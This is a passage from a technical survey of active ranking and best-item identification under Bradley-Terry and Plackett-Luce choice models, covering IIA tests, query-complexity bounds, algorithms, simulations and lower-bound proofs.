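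The rise from 10% to 60% does not necessarily mean that the fit gets worse. Going from five models to 21 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 210, which can make a small deviation easier to detect. The test also treats "i shown first" and "j shown first" as separate contests, so a preference for the first answer would count as misfit even if scores explained everything else. The test also does not measure whether a deviation is large enough to change the ranking.

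Makur and Singh prove that when every pair of n items receives T votes, the smallest deviation any test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nT). The deviation is roughly the root-mean-square difference between the true win probabilities and those of the closest model.

A test on pairs cannot detect the problem with the buses. The car and the two buses tie in every pairwise contest, so Bradley-Terry fits those contests perfectly with three equal scores. Only choices from larger subsets can reveal the violation, and there are very many subsets where one could occur. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices a reliable test needs grows at least in proportion to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the subsets under test. With 100 items, √d is about 99 for all pairs and about 19,400 for all subsets of five. With 50 items, it is about 170 million for all subsets of every size.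 These are worst-case figures without the constant factor, and a test for one suspected kind of violation can need far fewer choices.

Even a test of one pair against one set of three may need many samples. Luce roughly estimated in 1959 that it would take thousands. In the mixed population above, x's win probability over y is 0.625 in direct contests and 0.645 in the three-way counts. By a normal approximation, detecting this difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 9,000 direct comparisons and 11,000 three-way choices. Detecting the difference between 1/2 and 2/3 in the bus example takes only about 130 direct comparisons and 180 three-way choices. Seshadri and Ugander also cite simulations in which older tests of IIA often rejected it when it was true and often failed to reject it when it was false.

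### Near-best items under other noise distributions

Some guarantees hold without IIA. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, keep the random-utility model but allow the items' noise to be i.i.d. from a distribution other than Gumbel. An item i with fixed utility u_i is ε-best if u_i is less than ε below the highest utility. With Gumbel noise, ε is a tolerance on log-scores.

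The better of two items always has the better chance of winning, whatever other items are shown with them. Suppose u_i > u_j, and take any draw of the noise in which j wins. If we swap the noise of i and j, i's total exceeds j's old winning total, j's total falls below i's old total, and the other totals stay the same, so i wins. The swapped draw is as likely as the original, so every draw in which j wins is matched by an equally likely draw in which i wins.

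The odds can still change from subset to subset. With exponential noise of mean 1 and a utility difference of ln 2, i beats j with probability 3/4 when people see only these two, so the odds are 3. When the subset also contains strong competitors, the odds fall towards 2. Pooled counts then estimate a probability between 2/3 and 3/4, which is enough to identify the better item but not to measure the utility difference.

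Saha and Gopalan define the minimum advantage ratio of i over j as the smallest value of Pr(i | S)/Pr(j | S) over all subsets S of size k that contain both. Under Plackett-Luce the ratio is the same in every subset. For other noise they require it to be at least

1 + 4c(u_i − u_j)/(1 − 2c)

for some constant c > 0, which depends on the noise distribution but not on k. They prove bounds of this form for exponential, uniform and some gamma and Weibull noise, and for normal noise when the utilities are close. For Gumbel noise, c = 1/6 is small enough.

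Their algorithm finds an ε-best item with winner feedback in

O((n/(c²ε²)) log(k/δ))

queries. It needs c as an input, so its user must know something about the noise. In the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of (n/(c²ε²)) log(1/δ) queries, so the upper bound is within a factor of about log k of the best possible. Top-m feedback divides both bounds by m. For these noise distributions, then, giving up IIA changes the number of queries by at most a constant factor.

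This guarantee does not cover the bus example. A person who likes one bus likes the other, so the noise on the two buses is correlated, and swapping the car's noise value with the red bus's changes the joint probability of the noise values. Saha and Gopalan leave correlated noise to future work. The theorem also does not cover a population of separate groups, because its preferences are correlated too.

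### Condorcet winners

Another approach drops utilities and assumes only that there is a best item. For pairwise choices, this is the Condorcet winner, which beats every other item with probability above 1/2. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Identification of the Generalized Condorcet Winner in Multi-dueling Bandits*, study the generalization to subsets, where the winner is an item with the greatest chance of being chosen from every subset that contains it. They derive lower bounds on the number of queries needed to find it under several assumptions.

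A knockout tournament gives an upper bound on the number of queries. Suppose the generalized Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least h in winning probability in each subset of size k that contains it. The tournament divides the items into groups of k, queries each group repeatedly, keeps the item with the most wins in each group, and repeats with the survivors. By Hoeffding's inequality, (2/h²) ln(k/δ′) queries of a group make the chance of eliminating the winner at most δ′. The tournament needs about n/k groups, so the total is of order (n/(kh²)) log(k/δ), apart from a small allowance for the number of rounds. With 1,000 items, subsets of ten, h = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 560,000 queries.

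The assumption is stronger than it may appear. With three rewordings of A and one C, each version of A beats C when the two are compared alone, but people choose C most often when they see all four, so no item is a generalized Condorcet winner. The lead h also tends to shrink as subsets grow, because the same choices are spread over more items.

With pairwise queries, *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. To rule out any other item, an algorithm needs to find just one opponent that beats it. Suppose s opponents beat each such item with probability at least 1/2 + Δ. Finding one of them takes about n/s attempts per item. Apart from logarithmic factors, the search then takes about n²/(sΔ²) queries, and confirming the losses takes about (n/Δ²) log(1/δ) more. The number of search queries grows with n²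 if every other item loses only to the winner (s = 1), but linearly with n if each loses clearly to a fixed fraction of the items.

A cycle such as the one among x, y and z has no Condorcet winner, so the learner needs a different goal. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares three alternatives. The Borda winner has the highest chance of beating a random opponent, the Copeland winner beats the most opponents, and the von Neumann winner is a random mixture of items that wins at least half the time against any single item. Adding identical copies of an item can change the Borda or Copeland winner but not the von Neumann winner.

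Near-duplicates can change a ranking even when people only ever see pairs. Suppose x beats y with probability 0.55 and z with probability 0.60, while y beats z with probability 0.90. The average win probability is 0.575 for x and 0.675 for y, so y is the Borda winner even though x beats it more often than not. With six copies of y in the pool, the averages become 0.557 for x and 0.550 for each copy of y, so x becomes the Borda winner.

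### Transitivity and the triangle inequality

To rank all the items, an algorithm needs some regularity in the win probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i is better than j and j is better than l, then p_il is at least as large as both p_ij and p_jl. Fang and colleagues note that it holds in every model that depends on a difference of utilities through a regular function, including Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's model. The stochastic triangle inequality limits the advantage in the other direction:

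p_il − 1/2 ≤ (p_ij − 1/2) + (p_jl − 1/2).

The half-indifferent population has win rates of 0.625, 0.625 and 0.70. These rates violate the Bradley-Terry model but satisfy both conditions, since 0.70 exceeds 0.625 and 0.20 is less than 0.25. The cyclic population satisfies neither transitivity nor any weaker form of it.

Falahatgar and colleagues proved in 2017 that under both conditions, finding a near-best item takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) pairwise queries, where ε is a tolerance on win probabilities. In 2018 they found a ranking algorithm that needs on the order of (n/ε²) log n queries when δ is 1/n. The triangle inequality limits how errors add up. If the best item loses a knockout match to a rival within 0.01 of it, and that rival later loses the final to an item within 0.01 of the rival, the winner is within 0.02 of the best.

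They also showed in 2017 that under strong transitivity alone, an algorithm can still find a near-best item with a number of queries proportional to n, but ranking can require on the order of n². For example, strong transitivity allows every pair to be almost even except the best and worst items, which differ by 2ε. Comparisons with other items then reveal almost nothing about which pair must be in the right order, so an algorithm has to try a large share of all pairs. The triangle inequality rules this out because it doesn't allow a large gap between two items when both are nearly even with a third. With weak transitivity, which requires only that p_il be at least 1/2, even finding a near-best item can take on the order of n² queries.

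Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*, report that the 2018 work also estimates every pairwise win probability to within ε, with on the order of n log n × min(n, 1/ε)/ε² queries. This again works in models broader than Plackett-Luce. These pairwise estimates do not determine what people would choose from larger subsets.

Ranking by Borda score needs no assumption about how the win probabilities of different pairs are related. Comparing an item with a random opponent is equivalent to tossing a coin whose bias is the item's average win probability, so (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) comparisons per item are enough to order any two items whose averages differ by more than ε. Reinhard Heckel, Nihar Shah and colleagues studied adaptive versions of this method that recover a Borda ranking exactly. They proved that if win probabilities are bounded away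 from 0 and 1, knowing that the data follow Bradley-Terry or Thurstone's model reduces the number of queries by at most logarithmic factors. Their result applies to active pairwise ranking, where the algorithm can compare every item with many others, and doesn't show that the model is unnecessary for logged data or subset choices.

The table collects the growth rates. It omits constant factors and, in the rows for Condorcet winners, some logarithmic factors.

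| Assumption | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with advantage constant c | Near-best item | (n/(c²ε²)) log(k/δ) |
| Generalized Condorcet winner with lead h | Best item | (n/(kh²)) log(k/δ) |
| Condorcet winner, each other item loses only to it, by Δ | Best item | n²/Δ² + (n/Δ²) log(1/δ) |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Near-best item | (n/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Strong transitivity and triangle inequality | Ranking, δ = 1/n | (n/ε²) log n |
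| Strong transitivity only | Near-best item | proportional to n |
| Strong transitivity only | Ranking | proportional to n² |
| Weak transitivity only | Near-best item | proportional to n² |
| None | Borda ranking | (n/ε²) log(n/δ) |

### The case for keeping the simple model

The best argument for Bradley-Terry is that its ranking is meaningful even when the model is false. A maximum-likelihood fit chooses scores for which each item's expected number of wins equals its observed number. If every pair has the same number of votes, an item with a higher score also has more expected wins, so the fit ranks items by total wins, which is the Borda ranking. Fang and colleagues mention a related justification. Among all sets of win probabilities with given average scores for the items, Bradley-Terry has the greatest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

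The fitted probabilities may also be good enough. For the half-indifferent population, a fit to equal numbers of votes on all three pairs gives win probabilities of 0.612, 0.612 and 0.713, while the true values are 0.625, 0.625 and 0.70. The largest error is 0.013, well below a tolerance of 0.05. A test with enough data would reject the model, but the fitted ranking is still correct.

Seshadri and Ugander observe that people use Plackett-Luce mostly because it is easy to fit, predict with and interpret, while models without IIA usually have many more parameters or are harder to estimate. Their lower bound means that nobody can rule out every possible violation of IIA in a large pool with a realistic amount of data. A more general model might remove one kind of error and leave others.

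This defence works best for pairs with balanced data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) studies a different way of fitting scores, based on the long-run behaviour of a random walk between items. It shows that a deviation of order 1/√n from the model can make the ranking from this method differ from the Borda ranking, even when people compare every pair. With maximum likelihood, the agreement also disappears if some pairs receive more votes than others. In the half-indifferent population, if the log has votes on x against y and y against z but none on x against z, the model predicts a win probability of 0.735 for the missing pair instead of 0.70. There is no comparable defence for subsets that contain near-duplicates, because the model can reverse a clear majority however many choices people make.

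## Algorithms that find a near-best item or a near-correct ranking

Several algorithms have a proven bound on their worst-case query count under the Plackett-Luce model. All of them count wins within small subsets, and most use the pairwise-estimate lemma to treat v queries won by item i or item j as v direct comparisons of i and j. They differ in which comparisons they collect and in how they divide the tolerance ε and the error probability δ among their steps.

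### Keeping a running winner

Trace-the-Best, from *PAC Battling Bandits* by Saha and Gopalan, finds a near-best item by testing one current favourite against everything else:

1. Pick a random item as the running winner r.
2. Show r together with k − 1 new items, and repeat this query t = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times.
3. Let c be the item with the most wins. If c's win rate against r exceeds 1/2 + ε/2, make c the running winner. Otherwise keep r.
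4. Go back to step 2 until every item has appeared, then return the running winner.

The item c wins at least t/k of the queries, so the pair has at least (2/ε²) ln(2n/δ) counted wins. By the lemma, the chance that the win rate misses the win probability by ε/2 or more in a given direction is at most

exp(−2 × (t/k) × (ε/2)²) = δ/(2n).

Unless such a failure occurs, the running winner never gets worse, because an item no better than r will not pass the threshold of 1/2 + ε/2.

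In the round where the best item appears, the survivor must also be close to it. If the running winner r stays, the challenger c had a win rate against r of at most 1/2 + ε/2. The best item won no more often than c, so its win rate against r was no higher, and r is within the tolerance. If c replaces r, c is close to the best item because it won at least as many queries. Any later replacement can only be better, so the final running winner is ε-best under the win-probability criterion.

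There are about n/(k − 1) rounds, each with a number of queries proportional to k, so k cancels and the total is O((n/ε²) ln(n/δ)). The logarithm contains n because the running winner has to survive every later round, and one false replacement near the end could put a poor item in its place.

In the running example (A = 1.00, B = 0.90, C = 0.50, D = 0.02, E = 0.01) with k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, each round has about 8,500 queries. If B is the running winner when A appears, A's win probability is 0.526, just above the threshold of 0.525, so A replaces B only about 60% of the time. Either outcome is acceptable because B is near-best under the win-probability criterion at this tolerance.

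### Knockout rounds

Divide-and-Battle, from the same paper, replaces the running winner with a tournament. It splits the items into groups of k, queries each group repeatedly, keeps the item with the most wins in each group, and starts again with the survivors. Round s has its own tolerance ε_s and error probability δ_s, and each group gets

(k/(2ε_s²)) ln(k/δ_s)

queries. By the lemma, an item that is worse than the best of its group by more than ε_s finishes first with probability at most δ_s/k. A group has fewer than k such items, so it keeps an acceptable item with probability at least 1 − δ_s.

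The invariant is that the best survivor of a round is within ε_s of the best item that entered it. Only the group containing that best item has to keep an item within ε_s of it, regardless of mistakes in other groups, so the logarithm contains k instead of n.

Under Plackett-Luce, the final item's shortfall in win probability against the best item is at most the sum of the shortfalls from each round. Saha and Gopalan therefore multiply the tolerance ε_s by 3/4 and halve the failure probability δ_s each round, which keeps the totals within ε and δ. The smaller tolerance raises the number of queries per group by a factor of about 16/9 each round, but the number of groups falls by a factor of k. Later rounds therefore eventually use fewer and fewer queries, and the total is O((n/ε²) ln(k/δ)).

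Halving-Battle removes k from the logarithm too. It uses (k/(2ε_s²)) ln(4/δ_s) queries per group and keeps every item with at least as many wins as the group's median item. Any given bad item, one worse than the group's best by more than ε_s, finishes ahead of the best with probability at most δ_s/4. In a large group, some bad item will probably do so, but the group loses all its good items only if about k/2 bad items do. The expected number of bad items that finish ahead of the best is at most kδ_s/4, so by Markov's inequality the probability that k/2 of them do is at most δ_s/2.

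The total is then O((n/ε²) ln(1/δ)). The method must be able to show subsets of fewer than k items, because too few items remain in the last rounds to fill a group.

The next table compares the three methods for n = 100, k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05. Each query count is the total over all rounds, calculated with the constants in the published pseudocode.

| Algorithm | Growth rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|
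| Trace-the-Best | (n/ε²) ln(n/δ) | 1.3 million |
| Divide-and-Battle | (n/ε²) ln(k/δ) | 70 million |
| Halving-Battle | (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) | 21 million |

Trace-the-Best has the worst growth rate but needs by far the fewest queries. It can use the full tolerance ε in every round, while Divide-and-Battle starts with 3ε/32 and Halving-Battle with 3ε/16. Since queries grow as 1/ε², these smaller starting tolerances multiply the number of queries by about 114 and 28, respectively. The two tournaments avoid a factor of ln(2n/δ), but that factor is only 8.3 here. With these constants and k = 2, Halving-Battle would need fewer queries than Trace-the-Best only for lists of more than 10¹⁰⁰ items.

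### A pivot in every group

To rank all the items, an algorithm needs an estimate for each one on a common scale. Beat-the-Pivot, from *Active Ranking* by Saha and Gopalan, gets these estimates by comparing every item with the same near-best item:

1. Run Trace-the-Best with tolerance ε/2 and error probability δ/2. Its output is the pivot b. (In this role, the paper calls the procedure Find-the-Pivot.)
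2. Divide the other n − 1 items into groups of k − 1. If the last group is too small, fill it with random items from the other groups.
3. Add b to every group.
4. Query each group t = (512k/ε²) ln(8n/δ) times.
5. For each item i, compute its win rate against the pivot, w_i/(w_i + w_b), from the queries of its group.
6. Put b first and sort the other items by their win rates, from highest to lowest.

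The proof has to show that every win rate is within ε/16 of the true win probability. If the pivot's score is at least 1/2, that accuracy is enough to order any two items whose scores differ by more than ε.

Accurate win rates require enough counted wins for each pair of an item and the pivot, and this is one reason for choosing a near-best pivot. If b has a score of at least 1/2 and no other score exceeds 1, b wins at least one query in 2k on average. In t queries it therefore has an expected t/(2k) wins or more, and a Chernoff bound shows that it almost certainly has at least t/(4k). Even an item that never wins then has t/(4k) counted contests with the pivot. By the lemma, the chance that its win rate is off by more than ε/16 is at most

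2 exp(−2 × (t/(4k)) × (ε/16)²) = δ/(4n).

A weak pivot would not provide these counts. If E were the pivot and a query showed all five answers, the contest between D and E would gain a counted win only once in 81 queries. With A as the pivot, each other item's contest with A gains one in at least 41% of the queries. This problem does not arise when k = 2, because every query counts, but a weak pivot is still a poor choice because it makes the strong items hard to tell apart.

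There are about n/(k − 1) groups, and each needs a number of queries proportional to k, so k cancels again. The sort is correct only if all n − 1 estimates are accurate, so each may fail with probability only about δ/n. The total, including the search for the pivot, is O((n/ε²) ln(n/δ)) queries.

In the running example with A as the pivot and ε = 0.05, the estimates are accurate to within 0.0031. That is enough to order even D and E correctly, although the additive criterion allows either order.

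Trace-the-Best guarantees a near-best item under the win-probability criterion, but in the proof Saha and Gopalan treat this as an additive guarantee and conclude that the pivot's score is at least 1 − ε/2. A win probability of at least 1/2 − ε/2 against the best item implies only a score of at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 0.905 for ε = 0.05. Step 6 puts the pivot first, so the ranking could place an item with a score of 0.91 above one with a score of 1.00, a larger error than the tolerance allows.

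The algorithm is easy to repair. Running Trace-the-Best with tolerance ε/4 instead of ε/2 makes the pivot ε-best under the additive criterion. Another repair, which needs fewer samples, is to give the pivot a win rate of 1/2 against itself and sort it with the other items. The pivot then needs only a score of at least 1/2, and Trace-the-Best can find such a pivot with a tolerance of 1/6, however small ε is. Neither change affects the growth rate.

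### Stopping after a fixed number of pivot wins

Score-and-Rank, also from *Active Ranking*, uses the same pivot and groups but estimates score ratios with the renewal method. It queries each group until the pivot has won (576/ε²) ln(8n/δ) times, divides each item's wins by that number, and sorts the items by the result.

Estimates within ε/2 are enough, because dividing by the pivot's score never shrinks the gap between two items' scores. The pivot takes at most about 2k queries on average to win, so the total number of queries grows at the same rate as for Beat-the-Pivot, O((n/ε²) ln(n/δ)).

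Score-and-Rank and Beat-the-Pivot differ mainly on groups of weak items. The pivot wins most queries in these groups, so Score-and-Rank finishes early, whereas Beat-the-Pivot spends the same number of queries on every group. For k = 2, Score-and-Rank needs about half as many queries for an item with a score near zero as for one that matches the pivot. The constant of 576 is also larger than necessary, since the deviation bound that Saha and Gopalan prove for the renewal estimate would allow about 63.

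Both algorithms have versions for top-m feedback. Beat-the-Pivot uses rank breaking and divides the number of queries by m. Score-and-Rank counts how often each item appears in the list of m favourites, but the ratio of two items' counts does not estimate the ratio of their scores. If people see A, B and C and list two of them, A appears in 78% of the lists, B in 74% and C in 48%. The estimates for B and C relative to A then converge to 0.96 and 0.62 instead of the true ratios, 0.90 and 0.50. If people rank the whole subset, every item appears in every list, so all the estimates equal 1 and the resulting ranking is arbitrary.

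### Sorting with noisy comparisons

The two algorithms by Szörényi and colleagues use only pairs and collect their data by running quicksort. Quicksort picks a random item, compares every other item with it once, puts the winners above it and the losers below it, and then repeats this on each part. With noisy answers, each run returns a random ranking. Nir Ailon showed in 2008 that if the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, i comes out above j with probability exactly p_ij, even though the sort may not compare them directly.

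The reason is that odds multiply. Suppose the sort compares i and j with a third item b, and b separates them. The odds that i is on the upper side and j on the lower, and not the reverse, are

(θ_i/θ_b) × (θ_b/θ_j) = θ_i/θ_j,

which are the odds in a direct contest. If b does not separate them, they stay together and the same argument applies to the next split. Each sort therefore provides an unbiased observation for many pairs that never met.

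A full quicksort can take on the order of n² comparisons when the splits are very uneven, so Szörényi and colleagues stop it after a fixed budget. This leaves some pairs unordered, but the others are still ordered with the correct odds, because the decision to make a split never depends on its outcome. When they replaced quicksort with merge sort, their ranking algorithm became much less accurate on difficult lists.

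PLPAC, an algorithm for finding a near-best item, stops each sort after a single split. Each round compares a random item with all the others once and updates the win rate of every pair that the split separates. PLPAC drops an item when its win rate against some other item is clearly below 1/2. It stops when the data show that some remaining item loses to no other by more than ε. In the worst case it needs O((n/ε²) ln(n/(εδ))) queries, but it can stop much earlier when the best item is far ahead.

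PLPAC-AMPR (AMPR stands for "approximately most probable ranking") ranks all the items. For each item, it keeps lower and upper bounds on the number of items that are worse. The lower bound counts the items that this item clearly beats, and the upper bound adds the comparisons that are still undecided. If the ranges of two items do not overlap, their order is settled. The algorithm divides the items into clusters linked by overlapping ranges and sorts only within each cluster. It stops when the data show that every pair with overlapping ranges has a win probability within ε of 1/2.

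PLPAC-AMPR's bound is of order n log² n, one factor of log n more than Beat-the-Pivot's. The extra factor arises because PLPAC-AMPR needs about as many sorts as Beat-the-Pivot needs comparisons per item, and a full sort takes on the order of n log n comparisons. However, PLPAC-AMPR meets the win-probability criterion and needs no bound on the score ratio.

### Removing items as their places become clear

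PairwiseDefeatingTotalRanking (PDTR), by Ren and colleagues, ranks items without a pivot or a sort. It queries random subsets of k items from a pool and counts each item's wins. Item i "defeats" item j when the counts rule out that j's score is more than ε above i's. An item that defeats all the others in the pool leaves it and takes the highest free place in the ranking, while an item that all the others defeat leaves it and takes the lowest free place.

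Since a random subset may contain i without j, the fraction of wins w_i/(w_i + w_j) does not estimate p_ij here. Ren and colleagues prove a weaker property. If no score is more than C times another and i is better than j, then a query that one of them wins is won by i with probability at least

1/2 + α(θ_i − θ_j), where α = (k − 1)/(4(k + C − 1)).

For pairs, α is 1/(4(C + 1)), which is small when the scores are very unequal. Two strong items are then compared mostly with weak opponents that both beat, so their win counts hardly differ.

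An item also leaves the pool once it has won ln(1/δ*)/(4α²ε²) queries, where δ* is about δ/n². This limits the total to O((n/(α²ε²)) ln(n/δ)) queries. The growth rate matches Beat-the-Pivot's if C is a constant, but with pairs the limit grows roughly as C². For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the limit is 240 million queries when C = 10 and about 20 billion when C = 100.

Beat-the-Pivot doesn't need this assumption, because it always compares each item with the same pivot. PDTR's advantage is that it can place an item as soon as it has enough evidence, while Beat-the-Pivot fixes its number of queries in advance.

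TournamentKSelection, a related method, finds an ε-top-ℓ set. It divides the items into groups of at least 2ℓ, runs an early-stopping version of PDTR in each group until it has found ℓ good items, and repeats the process with the items it found. As in Halving-Battle, each round eliminates at least about half of the items, and the tolerance shrinks from round to round. For constant C, the method needs O((n/ε²) ln((ℓ + k)/δ)) queries.

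### What the printed constants cost

The next table again uses n = 100, k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05. All its ranking rows use the additive criterion.

| Procedure | Guarantee | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-the-Best | near-best item, win-probability criterion | 1.3 million |
| Trace-the-Best, smaller tolerance | near-best item, additive criterion | 20 million |
| Beat-the-Pivot | ranking | 400 million |
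| Score-and-Rank | ranking | 230 to 450 million |
| PDTR with C = 10 | ranking | up to 240 million |
| Every pair separately | ranking | 770 million |
| Pivot with tighter constants | ranking | 15 million |

Trace-the-Best makes (4/0.05²) × ln(4,000) ≈ 13,300 queries in each of its 99 rounds, or 1.3 million in all. Beat-the-Pivot compares each of the 99 other items with the pivot (1,024/0.05²) × ln(16,000) ≈ 3.97 million times, for a total of 393 million queries. Finding the pivot adds 6 million.

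Trace-the-Best needs 300 times fewer samples, partly because it meets a looser criterion. To meet the additive criterion, it has to run with a tolerance of 0.0128, which raises the number of samples to 20 million. The looser criterion therefore accounts for a factor of 15, leaving only a factor of 20 from other differences.

An alternative to using a pivot is to compare every pair separately. The matching tolerance on win probabilities is ε/4, or 0.0125. Suppose we estimate each of the 4,950 win rates to within half of that and record "i above j" only when i's estimated win rate against j exceeds 0.50625. Every recorded order is then correct, and every pair whose true win probability differs from 1/2 by more than the tolerance is recorded, so any ranking that agrees with the records is acceptable. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 156,000 queries per pair, or 770 million in total.

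Beat-the-Pivot thus saves only about half of the queries, even with 99 estimates instead of 4,950, because its loose constants cancel most of the advantage. The proof relies on only one counted win per 4k queries, or one in eight for k = 2, although every query counts in that case. It also uses a factor of 1/8 for the difference between win probabilities, where 2/9 is correct.

Each comparison with the pivot takes about 145,000 queries if we apply Hoeffding's inequality directly, use the better factor, and sort the pivot along with the other items. This reduces the total to about 15 million queries, less than a fiftieth of the number needed to compare every pair. Ranking all 100 items then takes no more than the 20 million queries that Trace-the-Best needs to find one near-best item under the additive criterion.

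For a list of a hundred items, the growth rates do not predict the number of queries, so the constants and the criterion matter more than a logarithmic factor when choosing a method. PLPAC-AMPR has the extra factor of log n, but a rough calculation from its printed confidence intervals, at the matching tolerance of 0.0125, also gives a few hundred million queries in unfavourable cases.

### Simulations

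*Active Ranking* includes simulations on four artificial score lists, each starting at 1:

- geo8 has 8 items, and each score is 0.875 times the one before.
- arith10 has 10 items in steps of 0.1.
- har20 has 20 items with scores 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.
- arith50 has 50 items in steps of 0.02.

Saha and Gopalan set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 and averaged their results over 50 runs. They measured a Kendall loss that counts only misordered pairs whose scores differ by more than ε. With pairwise queries, Beat-the-Pivot and Score-and-Rank had a lower loss than PLPAC-AMPR for the same number of queries. All three did worst on arith50, where PLPAC-AMPR was still very inaccurate after 10,000 queries. With top-m feedback, Beat-the-Pivot became more accurate as m increased.

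These results compare accuracy at a given budget and do not test the guarantees. With the printed constants, a single pair in geo8 needs (1,024/0.01²) × ln(640) ≈ 66 million queries, and the whole list needs more than 460 million. At budgets near 10,000 queries, Beat-the-Pivot completes only a tiny fraction of its schedule.

A small number of queries can still give good rankings on such a list. If 10,000 queries compare the best item in geo8 with each of the other seven, each of the seven gets about 1,430 comparisons. By a normal approximation, the resulting win rates put two neighbouring items in the right order about 95% of the time. The guarantee requires many more queries because it must hold for every possible list and for score differences as small as 0.01, whereas the smallest difference in geo8 is 0.056.

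The loss also favours the two algorithms designed for the additive criterion. About half of the neighbouring pairs in arith50 have a win probability below 0.51, so PLPAC-AMPR is allowed to leave them in the wrong order at ε = 0.01, but the loss counts each wrong order as an error. In har20, the scores of items 10 and 11 differ by only 0.009, so the loss does not penalise putting them in the wrong order, but PLPAC-AMPR has to order them correctly because item 10 beats item 11 with probability 0.524.

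Szörényi and colleagues ran their algorithms until the algorithms terminated, on lists of 5, 10 and 15 items with ε = 0. Over 100 repetitions, PLPAC needed fewer queries than earlier dueling-bandit methods, and PLPAC-AMPR returned the exact ranking in almost every run, although δ = 0.05 allowed five failures in a hundred. RankCentrality, a non-adaptive method that compares randomly chosen pairs, reached the same accuracy with slightly fewer comparisons, but it has no rule for deciding when it has enough data to stop.

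Ren and colleagues compared PDTR with PLPAC-AMPR and with a Borda ranking method on ten items whose scores were drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 and then rescaled. PLPAC-AMPR needed far more queries than PDTR. The Borda method was slightly better than PDTR for pairs, but PDTR was clearly better for subsets of five.

Ren and colleagues also simulated choices from three sets of real film rankings with four films each. PDTR and the Borda method performed about equally well when each query showed two films, and PDTR performed better when each query showed all four. They left PLPAC-AMPR out of this comparison because it did not finish in a reasonable time, which they link to earlier evidence that it performs poorly on data far from the Plackett-Luce model.

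## How many queries are necessary, and whether larger subsets help

The algorithms for finding near-best items and rankings need on the order of n/ε² queries times a logarithm, and showing people larger subsets barely changes that number. Lower bounds limit how much a new algorithm could improve on this, even one that makes better use of large subsets, because they prove that every algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least a certain number of queries on some list of scores. With winner feedback, the worst case grows as n/ε² whether people see two items at a time or fifty.

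### Two lists that demand different answers

The proofs extend the argument for telling a biased coin from a fair one. They start with a list of scores for which only one answer is acceptable, then change one item's score so that only a different answer is acceptable. The algorithm isn't told which list produced the responses, and each query provides little evidence, so it needs many queries to tell the two lists apart. Any of the other items could be the one changed, so the algorithm needs this evidence about each of them. The method is called a change of measure because it compares the probabilities of the same responses under two different lists.

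In *PAC Battling Bandits*, Saha and Gopalan apply it to the search for a near-best item. Let

R = (1/2 + ε) / (1/2 − ε),

which is 1.22 for ε = 0.05. Only ratios of scores matter, so it is convenient here to give an ordinary item a score of 1:

- In the original list, item 1 has score R and every other item has score 1. The others beat item 1 with probability exactly 1/2 − ε, which is just too low for an ε-best item under the win-probability criterion, so the algorithm must return item 1.
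- In list a, item a has score R² and all the other scores stay the same. Item a now beats item 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, so the algorithm must return item a.

There is one such alternative list for each of the n − 1 ordinary items.

Let N_S be the number of times the algorithm shows subset S, and let D_a(S) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the winner's distribution under the original list and under list a. A 2016 lemma by Emilie Kaufmann, Olivier Cappé and Aurélien Garivier then gives

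sum over S of E[N_S] D_a(S) ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ) ≥ ln(1/(2.4δ)),

where the average E is taken under the original list and kl(x, y) is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities x and y. The left-hand side is the total evidence that the responses provide against list a. The right-hand side is the evidence contained in the algorithm's answer, since it returns item 1 with probability at least 1 − δ under the original list and at most δ under list a. Turning responses into an answer cannot create evidence, so the left-hand side must be at least as large.

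### What one query reveals

If S does not contain item a, its winner has the same distribution under both lists and D_a(S) is zero. Otherwise, let X be the total score of S under the original list. Saha and Gopalan bound the divergence by a simpler expression, the sum of p²/p′ over the items in S minus 1, where p and p′ are an item's winning probabilities under the two lists. This works out to

D_a(S) ≤ (R − 1/R)² (X − 1)/X² ≤ (R − 1/R)²/k ≤ 256ε²/k.

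The second step holds because every score is at least 1, so X is at least k. The third uses R − 1/R = 8ε/(1 − 4ε²), which is at most 16ε when ε is at most 1/√8.

The factor 1/k appears because item a wins only about one query in k, and changing its score mainly changes how often it wins. A query about k items provides evidence about up to k alternative lists at once, but only 1/k as much about each, so the total is at most k × 256ε²/k = 256ε², whatever the subset size.

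Adding up the lemma's inequality for all n − 1 alternative lists gives the lower bound. If Q is the total number of queries, then

256ε² × E[Q] ≥ (n − 1) ln(1/(2.4δ)),

so E[Q] is at least of order (n/ε²) ln(1/δ). Halving-Battle's number of queries grows at the same rate, so neither the algorithm nor the bound can be improved by more than a constant factor.

The constant is very loose. For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires only 328 queries. Using the exact divergences for these two lists raises the figure for pairs to about 6,600. Trace-the-Best makes 1.3 million queries.

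The cancellation of k is also only approximate. When the items are nearly equal, the factor (X − 1)/X² is close to (1 − 1/k)/k, so the total evidence in a query is proportional to 1 − 1/k. This quantity is 0.5 for a pair, 0.9 for a subset of ten and never more than 1. Larger subsets can therefore reduce the number of queries in this case by a factor of about two at most, however large k is.

Saha and Gopalan also give a rough explanation in terms of information. Naming one of k items conveys at most ln k nats of information, which grows slowly with k. This bound would allow a ten-item query to be up to 3.3 times as informative as a two-item query. The actual ratio for nearly equal items is 1.8, because the winner is determined mostly by chance.

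### The extra logarithm for sets and rankings

A search for one near-best item can misjudge many bad items and still succeed, as long as it keeps a good one. A ranking algorithm fails if it badly misplaces even one item, and the lower bound on its queries is of order (n/ε²) ln(n/δ), with ln(n/δ) replacing the ln(1/δ) in the bound for finding one item. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this makes the bound about 2.5 times as large.

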